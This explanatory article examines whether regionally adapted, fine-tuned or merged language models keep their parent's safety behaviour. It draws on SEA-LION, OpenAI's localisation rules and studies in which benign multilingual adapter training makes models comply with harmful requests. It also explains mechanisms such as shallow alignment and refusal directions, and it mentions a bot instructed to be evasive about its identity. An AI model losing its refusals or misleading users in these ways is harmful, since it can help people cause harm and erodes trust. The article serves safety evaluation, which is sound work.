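# Do regional adapters and merged variants keep a base model's safety behaviour?

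## What a regional variant is and what it should preserve

A regional variant is a version of an AI language model that a developer or government has adapted to the language, law or norms of a country or region. Few countries can build a leading model from nothing, so most projects adapt a finished one, the parent model. Engineers often call this the "base model", but they also use that term for a model that has had no safety training, so "parent" is clearer. Demand comes partly from governments. OpenAI's statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes governments that want to build AI together with the company, not only receive a translated product.

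The base model has normally gone through safety training. It refuses requests for bomb-making instructions, and its developers want it to admit ignorance rather than invent an answer. People who adapt a model to Thai or Estonian rarely set out to remove these behaviours. But the behaviours depend on the same weights that the adaptation changes, so one has to measure whether they remain.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

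A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer multiplies its input by its matrices, and the model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text.

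Pretraining applies this to a very large amount of general text. For example, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *OPENSEAL*, built their Southeast Asian model on OLMo 2, an open English model already trained on four trillion tokens. A pretrained model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it only continues text. It may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper, and it will probably complete a recipe for poison if given the opening lines.

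Instruction training teaches a pretrained model to answer requests. Developers collect pairs of a request and a good reply, often millions of them, and train the model to predict the reply. Preference training usually follows. It uses two replies to the same request, one of which a person or another model has judged better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. Safety training uses the same methods with examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. It should also pair requests that merely sound dangerous ("how do I kill a Python process?") with ordinary help, because a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse too much.

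Refusal is a learned behaviour like any other, and the network has no separate safety part that a developer could lock before changing the rest. For honest answers, the facts come mostly from pretraining, while the habit of stating them plainly or admitting ignorance comes mostly from later training stages. A variant could therefore keep its knowledge and still become less honest about it.

Safety training also generalises imperfectly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that its models do not always behave as intended, partly because a model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then act differently in situations unlike those it saw. If most of the safety data was in English, a harmful request in Khmer may well be such a situation, even for the unadapted base model. OpenAI adds that its products include other layers besides the model, such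 as monitoring and policy enforcement. A ministry that downloads an open model gets only the weights and has to supply those layers itself.

### From a prompt to a merge

The simplest form of adaptation is a prompt, which does not change the model's weights. A developer adds instructions before the conversation, such as to answer in Estonian, follow the national curriculum, or refer to local law. Removing the instructions restores the base model's original behaviour. A prompt can change behaviour substantially, including safety behaviour, but it cannot teach the model a language it can barely use.

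An adapter goes one step further. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the parent's weights and trains a small addition to some of the matrices. In place of a weight matrix W the variant uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is a small whole number that the developer picks, and α is a constant that scales the addition. Training normally begins with B at zero, so W′ equals W and the variant starts out identical to its parent.

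A square matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns is common in models of seven or eight billion parameters (here, a parameter is a trainable number, the same as a weight). Training the matrix in full means adjusting 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is one 128th of the full matrix, or 0.78 per cent. A model with 32 layers and four such matrices in each would need 128 pairs of B and A, which together would hold as many numbers as a single full matrix.

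Adapters suit regional work because one copy of the parent can stay in memory while a small file for each country is switched in and out. A small adapter can still be harmful, since the product BA is a full matrix that generally changes all 16.8 million entries of W. The rank means that the update responds to only 16 independent directions in the layer's input, but it does not limit how large the change can be.

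Continued pretraining changes far more. The developer resumes next-token prediction on a large body of regional text, usually updating every weight. The model can lose much of what the parent learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The common remedy is replay, which means mixing in text of a kind the model has seen before. Nguyen and colleagues used replay for one block of data in four. They trained their seven-billion-parameter model on 34.7 billion tokens in 180 hours on eight graphics processors, for under 12,000 US dollars, so even institutions with quite modest budgets can use this method. They started from a pretrained OLMo 2, which had no safety training to lose. Replaying ordinary English text helps preserve the model's English, but such text contains few examples of an assistant declining a request, so there is no obvious reason for it to preserve refusals. After continued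 pretraining, the developer has to teach the model to follow instructions again, and the safety of the resulting model depends heavily on what that second round of training includes.

Merging involves no training at all. Write θ for the complete list of a model's weights, θ_0 for the weights before some fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of data) and θ_ft for the weights after it. The difference is the task vector:

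τ = θ_ft − θ_0

A task vector records, for every single weight, how far the fine-tuning moved it and in which direction. A merge adds several of them to a common starting point:

θ = θ_0 + Σ λ_i τ_i

Here τ_i is the task vector of the i-th fine-tuned model, λ_i is a number that sets how much of it to add, and Σ means the sum over all the models. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the parent, 0.56 in a variant trained on Thai and 0.47 in a variant trained on local law. The task vector entries for that weight are +0.06 and −0.03. With both λ set to 1, the merged weight is 0.53, and with both set to 0.5, it is 0.515, the average of the two variants. The changes have partly cancelled, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether the part that cancelled mattered for Thai, for law or for refusing to help a poisoner.

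The sum makes sense only for models with the same architecture, and it works well mainly when they descend from the same ancestor. It also applies to adapters, because the task vector of a LoRA adapter on the matrix W is (α/r)BA. The sum of two rank-16 adapters can have a rank of up to 32, so the merged result no longer fits in a file of the original size. Merging comes last here because people usually merge models that have already been through other training. But with small values of λ, a merged model can be closer to the parent than one that has had continued pretraining.

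Developers combine these methods. SeaLLM 3, another Southeast Asian model, began as Alibaba's Qwen 2. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the developers trained it on one language at a time, updating only a small set of weights they had identified as specific to that language, and then merged the single-language models into one.

### SEA-LION, a family with several parents

The best documented example is SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), which the national programme AI Singapore develops and releases openly. Its developers have changed its base model several times.

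| Version | Starting model | Parameters | Tokens of continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| v3 | Llama 3.1 Instruct (Meta) | 8 billion | 200 billion |
| v3 | Gemma 2 (Google) | 9 billion | 200 billion |
| v4 | Gemma 3 (Google) | 27 billion | about 500 billion |
| v4 | Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 32 billion | about 100 billion |
| v4.8 | Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 30 billion | 150 billion |
| v4.8 | Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 120 billion | 33.5 billion |

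Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe in *SEA-LION* how they made version 3. They ran small trials of ten billion tokens each to find a good mixture of text, and settled on 55 per cent Southeast Asian languages, 25 per cent English and 20 per cent computer code. Continued pretraining on that mixture took about six days for the Llama model and ten for the Gemma model.

The team then ran two rounds of instruction training. One used about 9.5 million pairs, mainly in English and mostly covering reasoning, mathematics and code. The other used about 7.3 million, including five million in Southeast Asian languages that two larger models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, had generated. For the Llama version, the team merged the results of both rounds into the continually pretrained model, then merged that with three finished models descended from Llama, including the original Llama 3.1 Instruct.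 After a round of preference training, they merged once more, again with the original Llama as the starting point. They used several merging algorithms, all refinements of the sum above.

The benchmark scores show why Ng and colleagues kept returning to the original model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions in English, Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 77.0. The variant scored 62.9 after continued pretraining and the first round of instruction training. Ng and colleagues count that as a recovery of 3.9 points, which implies a score of about 59 right after continued pretraining. The finished variant scored 80.4. On SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, preference training lowered the variant's average from 58.0 to 51.3, and the last merge raised it to 61.8, compared with 41.5 for the parent. The method clearly adds languages without losing English,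 at least at eight billion parameters.

There is less evidence about safety. The parent model learned to follow instructions after pretraining, and continued pretraining removed much of that ability. The parent also learned to refuse requests in those later stages, so one would expect refusals to suffer too. However, the scores that Ng and colleagues report for version 3 cover language understanding, reasoning, instruction following and chat, but not refusals. They chose which models to merge based on licence, suitability for merging and performance.

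A regional variant can also have more than one parent. The Llama variant started from an instruction-trained model, while the Gemma variant started from a model that had only been pretrained, and Google's instruction-trained Gemma was merged in later. Both learned from replies written by other companies' models. For version 4.8, AI Singapore trained its models to imitate the output of a much larger Nemotron model, then merged each with a finished Nvidia model. A variant's tendency to refuse or comply may come from any of these ancestors, so a fair comparison has to specify which one the variant is being compared with.

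### What localisation may not change

We can call a change a loss only if we know what the variant was supposed to keep. OpenAI published a list of what should be kept in its localisation statement of 6 February 2026, when it was piloting a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia as part of ChatGPT Edu, its edition for educational institutions. The pilot incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. OpenAI does not explain how it works technically, so it could use prompts alone or changed weights.

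The list draws on the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how it wants its models to behave. Each rule in it has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override rules at the root or system level. Developer-level and user-level rules rank below these and apply by default until someone with enough authority explicitly overrides them. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them.

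OpenAI sets red lines that apply to every deployment, expressly including those it arranges with governments. It will not let its models enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also will not let them be used for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode participation in civic life. Finally, it commits to protecting people's privacy when they use AI.

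Other commitments cover only the products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. In these products, people should have easy access to trustworthy information relevant to their safety. Localisation may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law forces the company to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It must also label any added material.

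OpenAI encourages, but does not require, developers who build on its models and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer commitments. ChatGPT Edu looks like a subscription of that kind. If so, OpenAI only recommends the rule on the balance of facts in Estonian schools, though it promises to follow the rule on a student's private account.

Developers can adjust honesty in other ways too. The Model Spec's rules on objectivity and on not lying both have user-level authority, so a developer can switch them off by explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company bot is told to be evasive about which model it runs on. OpenAI counts the evasive answer as correct behaviour, but warns that misleading people in this way may break its usage policies. The principle that no topic is off limits ranks lower still, as a guideline. Under it, the model should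 fully answer a question about Tiananmen Square, for example. The clause that protects the Spec from localisation applies only to rules above guideline level, so it does not cover this principle. But if a model in a consumer product left out information on such a topic without saying so, it would still conflict with the rules on objectivity and lying, since OpenAI counts deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying.

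That clause makes an exception for legal compliance, which the matching line of the February statement leaves out. The two texts probably have the same effect in practice, because both include rules for marking what has been removed for legal reasons. Together they allow a law to limit what the model tells people, provided the limits are visible.

These clauses come from the Model Spec of October 2025. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version organised around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

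### Intended change and drift

Safety drift is any change in safety behaviour between a parent model and its variant, in either direction. Some drift is deliberate. For example, the makers of a variant for Germany may want it to decline to design a poster with a swastika, because German law restricts the display of the symbol. Other drift is unintended. The same variant might begin to explain how to make nerve gas when asked in German, or become reluctant to explain the dose of a common painkiller, though its makers wanted neither change and German law doesn't require them.

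An intended change differs from an accidental one in that someone decided on it and wrote it down beforehand. OpenAI makes a similar argument for having a public specification, which is that it lets outsiders tell a bug from a feature. The company says it treats behaviour that departs from the Spec because of accidents in training as a serious bug. It adds that defaults such as truthfulness should not "quietly drift", and that someone who wants a different factual stance should have to say so explicitly. For a regional variant, the equivalent would be a list of local changes drawn up before training. A list written afterwards is weak evidence that the changes were intended, since almost any shift in behaviour can then be described as a local norm.

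Some changes are faults even when the developer intends them. For example, a government may order a developer to omit a massacre from its model's history answers, and the developer may comply. If the model conceals the omission, it has become less honest, and the concealment would breach OpenAI's consumer rules even where the omission is lawful.

Checking a variant against a written list of rules can also give a different result from comparing it with its parent, because the parent may not follow every rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. If a parent already answers dangerous questions in Estonian, the variant will inherit the fault, and a comparison of the two models will find no drift even though the variant breaks the rules it was supposed to keep.

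## Why a small change in the weights can weaken refusals

Adapting a model to Estonian with schoolbooks, news and everyday questions may weaken its refusals, even if none of that text mentions poisons or bombs. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and answers, and gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after the training. GPT-4, the judge model, scored every answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, another harmless dataset, had a somewhat smaller effect on both models. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models were forgetting their safety training,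 or that training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, but they didn't test either idea.

Later results were less uniform. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters on five harmless datasets, and measured safety after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two and then rarer again. By the end, only the one-billion-parameter Llama was less safe on average than at the start. The two largest models were about as safe as before, and a four-billion-parameter Qwen had become safer. Some of the apparent harm came from errors by the model judging the answers. Models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety questions with a single letter, and the judge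 labelled many of these letters unsafe.

A good explanation has to account for why harmless training can weaken refusals within a few steps, and why the same data weakens them in one model but barely affects them in another.

### Directions in the activations

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In a model of eight billion parameters the list often has 4,096 entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. To find a direction in this space that goes with harm, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average the activations of each group at one layer, and subtract:

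v = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, did this with 44 prompts of each kind, reading the activations at the last token of the prompt. They credit Arditi and colleagues (2024) and Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) with establishing that refusal depends on particular directions, or on subspaces of several dimensions. (A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few directions, as a flat sheet is a two-dimensional subspace of a room.)

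There is evidence that refusal directions help to cause refusals rather than merely accompany them. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, added a refusal direction to the activations of six Llama and Gemma models while they were answering. In the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the refusal rate rose from 34.8 to 90.2 per cent for crime-related requests and from 1.4 to 68.0 per cent for harmless ones.

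Training on an unrelated subject could weaken refusals because every prompt passes through the same matrices. Suppose training changes a layer's matrix from W to W + ΔW. For an input h, the layer's output then shifts by ΔW·h. A change that improves answers about Estonian grammar therefore also shifts the activations for a question about nerve gas. If that shift runs against the refusal direction, later layers receive a weaker refusal signal, and the modified model may answer a request that the parent only just refused.

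Researchers disagree about whether one direction is enough to control refusal. Arditi and colleagues describe a single direction, Wollschläger and colleagues describe a region of several dimensions, and Hawkins and colleagues cite further work in which the pattern depends on the model's architecture. The Gemma result suggests that the two sides may be describing different things. One direction was enough to make the model refuse, but it worked poorly for selecting what to refuse, which probably depends on more of the network.

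Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether harm has its own region of the model's activation space. They compared activations on mathematics problems with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. If harm had its own region, the two harmful sets should have overlapped most with each other, but in some cases each overlapped more with the mathematics. However, they compared the directions in which activations vary most, and a refusal direction could determine whether the model refuses without being among these. They also read the activations at the last token the model had generated. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal of harm is weak at generated tokens and much clearer at the markers that open the assistant's turn, where a simple linear test separates harmful from harmless cases well. The result of Ponkshe and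 colleagues is therefore evidence against a large separate region for harm, but much weaker evidence against a narrow direction read at those markers.

The most relevant finding for regional variants dates from 2025. Kasliwal and colleagues summarise it as showing that a refusal direction found with prompts in one language also works in others. If Thai and English refusals depend on the same direction, training in Thai can disturb refusals in English. Refusals in the two languages may still change by different amounts, because the model may recognise harm less reliably in one of them, and this recognition happens before the shared direction has any effect.

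This account identifies part of the mechanism but doesn't predict when that mechanism will fail. Hawkins and colleagues found that in multilingual fine-tunes, larger drift in such directions went with more compliance in some models and less in others. Identifying a direction in the activations also doesn't explain why training on harmless text would push against it.

### The first words of an answer

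In another account, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that refusals usually open with the same few words. On harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and a seven-billion-parameter Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time. When they started the answers of the pretrained-only models with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. A pretrained model has learned from ordinary text that instructions don't usually follow an apology.

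Safety training could therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening of a response. To check, Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the safety-trained and pretrained models gave for the next token at each point in harmful answers. They measured the difference using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. This pattern arises because people who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer, and a model that has learned to open with an apology rarely produces a harmful beginning for preference training to penalise.

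Safety training is fragile if it only makes the opening of a harmful answer less likely. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose safety training has cut the first factor to 0.001 but left the second at 0.9. The product is 0.0009, which looks safe. If later training raises the probability of the opening to 0.1, the product becomes 0.09, which is 100 times as high, even though the model's behaviour after the opening hasn't changed. Harmless training data might easily have this effect, because its answers go straight to the content.

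The best evidence for the account is an experiment in which Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to those of later tokens. Ordinary training on Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, raised the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. With the penalty, the share rose to only 3.2 per cent, and the summaries were almost as good. After training on a dataset of database queries, the share was 15.4 per cent without the penalty and 3.2 per cent with it.

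But ordinary training on the same dataset, Samsum, raised Gemma's rate only from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent, although its refusals were just as formulaic and its divergence was also concentrated at the start. Shallow alignment may make a model vulnerable, but some other factor must determine whether a particular dataset weakens its refusals. The experiments also used English requests and two models from before mid-2024. A refusal in Khmer begins with different tokens, and it is unclear how far training protects an opening that the parent model rarely used.

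"Shallow" describes what the model writes, but not necessarily what it detects. When *Any-Depth Alignment* inserted the turn markers and read the activations there, the internal signal of harm became clearer as a harmful answer went on. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. With its own method, however, the model assesses the request before deciding whether to answer, and the effect of training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. So shallowness results from common training methods, and developers can train for a different pattern.

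### Sensitive directions in the weights

Neither account explains why harmless training should change the weights behind refusals when a model has billions of others. Researchers usually claim that the weight changes relevant to safety lie in a low-dimensional subspace, meaning that they combine only a few directions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) supports this claim with gradients, the weight changes that would most quickly improve the model's fit to an example. Gradients from different refusal examples pointed in nearly the same few directions, so one example could replace a whole batch.

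A standard approximation expresses what sensitivity means here. Write δ for the update, i.e. the task vector of the fine-tuning. Let the safety loss be a number that is low when the model gives the desired answers to safety-relevant prompts. For a small update, the change in that loss is roughly

gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the slope of the loss at the parent's weights, and H is a matrix that records its curvature, i.e. how quickly the slope changes in each direction. The symbol ᵀ means that a column of numbers is written as a row. If the parent sits at a minimum of the safety loss, the slope is zero, and this leaves

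change in safety loss ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

In a model with only two weights, H might have 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The loss would then curve steeply along the first weight and gently along the second. The three updates below have the same length to within rounding.

| Update δ | Calculation | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | ½ × 100 × 0.1² | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.1) | ½ × 1 × 0.1² | 0.005 |
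| (0.02, 0.098) | ½ × (100 × 0.02² + 1 × 0.098²) | about 0.025 |

The first update does a hundred times as much harm as the second. The third points almost the same way as the second, but its slight turn towards the sensitive weight makes it five times as harmful. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to its effect on safety. (When one adds two updates together, the formula also gains a term for their interaction, which matters for variants built from separate modules.)

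The short formula assumes that the parent model is at a minimum of the loss and that the update is small. Real parents are not at a minimum, since they still answer some harmful requests, so the slope term remains and an update can make the model safer. At a minimum, the curvature term can only add to the loss, so the short formula cannot describe the Qwen model that improved in the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. Defining the loss as the KL divergence from the parent's own answers makes the slope exactly zero, but the loss then measures any change in behaviour, including improvements. The update must be small because the omitted terms grow with its cube. A short adapter run may qualify, but continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, as in SEA-LION, very probably does not. Finally, the loss changes smoothly while refusal is closer to all-or-nothing, so a small rise in loss may flip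 many borderline answers or none.

An update that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can bend into them during training, as the third update in the table has begun to do. This happens because training follows the slope of its own task, and that slope changes direction as the weights move. A random update would mostly miss the sensitive directions. If 1,000 directions out of eight billion were sensitive, they would contain, on average, only one eight-millionth of the update's squared length. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result and explains why it is falsely reassuring about training. Under the paper's conditions, the sensitive part of the update grows at least with the square of training time, and the safety loss grows with the square of that part. Doubling the training time would then multiply the loss by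 about sixteen, which would look like a sudden failure after a period of little change.

The theorem covers only the beginning of training, and it requires the task's curvature to push towards the sensitive directions. Measuring that push in real models takes too much computation, so Springer and colleagues instead measured how far finished updates overlapped with the sensitive directions, in a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model of three billion. When they trained all the weights, the overlap mostly separated the more harmful datasets from the less harmful ones. Adapters showed no such clear relationship, which is a serious gap for regional work. The results also varied widely between models. After adapter training on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen's average harmfulness score rose from 1.24 to 3.63 on a scale of 1 to 5, while Llama's stayed at about 1.1.

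Harmless training may reach the sensitive directions simply because those directions aren't specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues found the main directions in which the weights differed between the pretrained and safety-trained versions of five Llama and Qwen models, which had one to seven billion parameters. They then trained the models further, on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This part increased both mathematical skill and harmfulness more than a random part of the same size did. When they trained on a mixture and removed these directions from the update, mathematical skill and harmfulness both fell. The main directions of the mathematics and harmful updates also overlapped more with each other than either did with the reversed safety update.

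The few weight changes that affect refusals can also affect nearly everything else the model does, so this overlap is consistent with the evidence from gradients. I think the overlap is the most plausible explanation for why benign fine-tuning interferes with refusals at all, because it doesn't require training to follow a specially curved path through the weights. It is a problem for repair methods that project updates away from a safety subspace, because the projection would also remove some of what the adaptation was meant to teach.

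### Shifted or erased

This leaves open whether a variant that refuses less has lost what it learned or merely uses it less. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it. They measured the loss, or prediction error, of six models, most with seven to 13 billion parameters, on each of 330 harmful texts before and after training on Dolly. The losses before and after training correlated strongly for harmful texts (0.77 to 0.995) but far less for ordinary instruction data (−0.06 to 0.55). The researchers also mapped how small changes to the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 affect its loss, and the map for harmful text kept almost the same shape after training.

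The correlation is not enough to support the conclusion. It measures whether the texts that were hard to predict before are still the hard ones, so it would be perfect even if every loss had fallen by the same amount. It also does not directly measure refusals. In the same study, adapter training on Dolly raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.4 to 25.5 per cent in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and from zero to 24.7 per cent in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The structure that stayed the same was evidently not enough to keep the models refusing. Another possible explanation is that training simply changed predictions most on the kind of text it used, since Dolly resembles the ordinary instruction data and not the harmful texts. A comparison with harmless text unlike Dolly, such as poetry or legal statutes, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

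Refusals are easy to restore, which is better evidence for "shifted". Bach and colleagues cut the Llama model's harmful responses to 3.0 per cent with a correction to the adapter that left its performance on Dolly nearly unchanged, and in *Safety at One Shot* a single refusal example was enough to recover much of the lost behaviour. A model that had to learn from nothing which requests are harmful would presumably need far more. However, the models that Bach and colleagues repaired had been through only a short adapter run on harmless English data, so we can infer little from them about a variant trained for months on regional text, which may have lost more of the original training.

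## Refusals after adapter training in different languages

Most of the experiments described so far used harmless training data in English. A regional adapter is trained on text in a language such as Hindi or Portuguese, and most people will also use it in that language. The language of the training data and the language of a harmful request could both affect whether the model refuses. Hawkins and colleagues varied both in what is probably the most thorough controlled study of the question, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

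### The same thousand examples in nine languages

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to write 1,000 English request-and-answer pairs modelled on the Dolly dataset. They checked by hand that none touched on a harmful subject. The model then translated the pairs into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Since the content is the same in every version, a difference between the Greek and Danish variants should come from the language or the translation.

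The parents were six small instruction-trained models: Gemma 3 with one and four billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with one and three billion, and Qwen 3 with 0.6 and four billion. For each parent and each of nine languages, the researchers trained three adapters with different random seeds for one pass through the data and three more for three passes, which produced 324 variants. They also evaluated the six parents and 27 variants from a gentler training run, for a total of 357 models.

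The main test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Every variant received the requests in English and in its own training language. Google Translate translated the requests, because language models often refused to. Native speakers then read all 440 requests in each language and rewrote the faulty ones. A translation model translated the non-English answers into English, and a judge model labelled each answer as complying or not.

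### What happened to each model

The table gives compliance rates in per cent for the smallest model of each family and three of the training languages, after one pass through the data. The values 2 and 8 are α/r, the factor that scales an adapter's update. The main experiments used 8.

| Parent | Trained in | English requests: parent | α/r = 2 | α/r = 8 | Requests in training language: parent | α/r = 2 | α/r = 8 |
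|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
| | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
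| | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

The one-billion-parameter Gemma changed the most. Its compliance with the English requests rose from less than a third to about two thirds or three quarters. Every training language except Irish caused a large increase, both in English and in the training language. The variants' compliance with harmless requests hardly changed, so they had not simply become more willing to answer everything.

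The smallest Llama also complied with English requests more often after training in any of the nine languages, but the increases were smaller. Results in the training languages were mixed, with compliance roughly doubling in Portuguese and falling in Hindi. One English request was for the most covert place in London to commit a murder. The variants trained in English refused it with all three seeds, while those trained in Chinese answered it with all three.

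In the smallest Qwen, by contrast, training lowered the rate of compliance with harmful requests in both tests for every language except Chinese. Its parent already complied with 83.2 per cent of the harmful English requests, so there was little refusal to lose. The drop may not be a safety improvement, because the variants also carried out fewer harmless requests, which Hawkins and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model was collapsing. A model that can no longer produce useful answers will also fail to carry out harmful requests.

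The larger models changed less, though the result for the four-billion-parameter Gemma is probably the most important for regional work. Training in English barely changed its compliance with harmful English requests, and training in other languages generally lowered it. However, compliance rose sharply in the training languages. The Portuguese variant complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as its parent did. A developer who tested only in English would probably have released this variant as at least as safe as the original.

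With the three-billion-parameter Llama, a developer could have made the opposite mistake by testing a variant only in its training language. Training in any of the nine languages made the model more compliant in English, but only the English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish variants became more compliant in their own training language. Someone testing the Greek variant only in Greek would have missed the increase in English, which people in Greece can also use with it.

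The four-billion-parameter Qwen mostly became less compliant with harmful requests. The variants trained in Irish, Portuguese and Spanish also carried out fewer harmless requests, as the smallest Qwen had. The variants trained in other languages showed no such clear loss, and their general capability held steady or improved, so some of them may really have become safer.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that training in other languages amplifies the effect of training in English. In two thirds of cases, compliance rose by a larger factor when they trained and tested a model in another language than when they did both in English. But the factor depends heavily on the starting rate, which was usually lower outside English. The smallest Gemma's compliance rose by a factor of 2.5 in Hindi, from 16.6 to 42.0 per cent, and by a factor of 2.2 in English, from 30.2 to 65.5 per cent. The English increase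 was larger in percentage points, 35 against 25. A low starting rate can also mean that the parent model wrote the language too badly to give a usable answer. If that was true of Hindi, part of the increase comes from better Hindi rather than weaker refusals, though the result is the same for someone with a harmful purpose.

### Gentler training

Hawkins and colleagues chose a fairly aggressive ratio of 8 so that the models would change enough to reveal risks, then repeated part of the experiment with a ratio of 2. The lower ratio helped a good deal in English, where the increase for the smallest Gemma trained in Portuguese shrank from 41.8 points to 6.6. This fits Qi and colleagues' earlier finding that larger training steps do more damage.

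Lowering the ratio helped much less in the training languages. The same Portuguese adapter still raised compliance in Portuguese from 17.7 to 42.5 per cent, and for Hindi the lower ratio made no real difference (43.3 against 42.0 per cent). So a developer who lowers the ratio until the English score looks acceptable may leave most of the problem in place for the adapter's intended users.

Hawkins and colleagues write that every model in this check drifted significantly even with the gentler setting. That claim seems too strong for the smallest Llama trained in English, whose rate went from 34.5 to 35.0 per cent, a difference of about two requests in 440.

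Longer training did not increase compliance much. After three passes, the English results were mostly similar to those after one, and compliance in the training language was often lower. After five passes, it frequently dropped to zero, again probably because the models had stopped working properly.

### What might predict the change

Scores on a standard capability test did not consistently predict safety drift. Hawkins and colleagues ran TinyMMLU, a shortened multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, on every variant. Among the smallest Gemma's variants, those that scored better also complied with more harmful requests, and the larger Llama showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The smaller Llama became more compliant as its score fell. In the remaining three models, compliance generally fell while capability stayed level or rose. The smallest Qwen was one of these three, so the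 exam also missed the degradation that appeared when the researchers gave that model ordinary requests.

They also tested whether the effect depends on how much material exists in a language, using a published scale from 0 to 5 that puts Irish at 2 and English, Chinese and Spanish at 5. For each model, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this level and the relative change in compliance. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. In the training-language tests, it was 0.84 for the smallest Llama (p = 0.005) and 0.70 for the smallest Gemma (p = 0.035). It was lower for the larger model in each family, and none of the correlations for the English tests was statistically significant.

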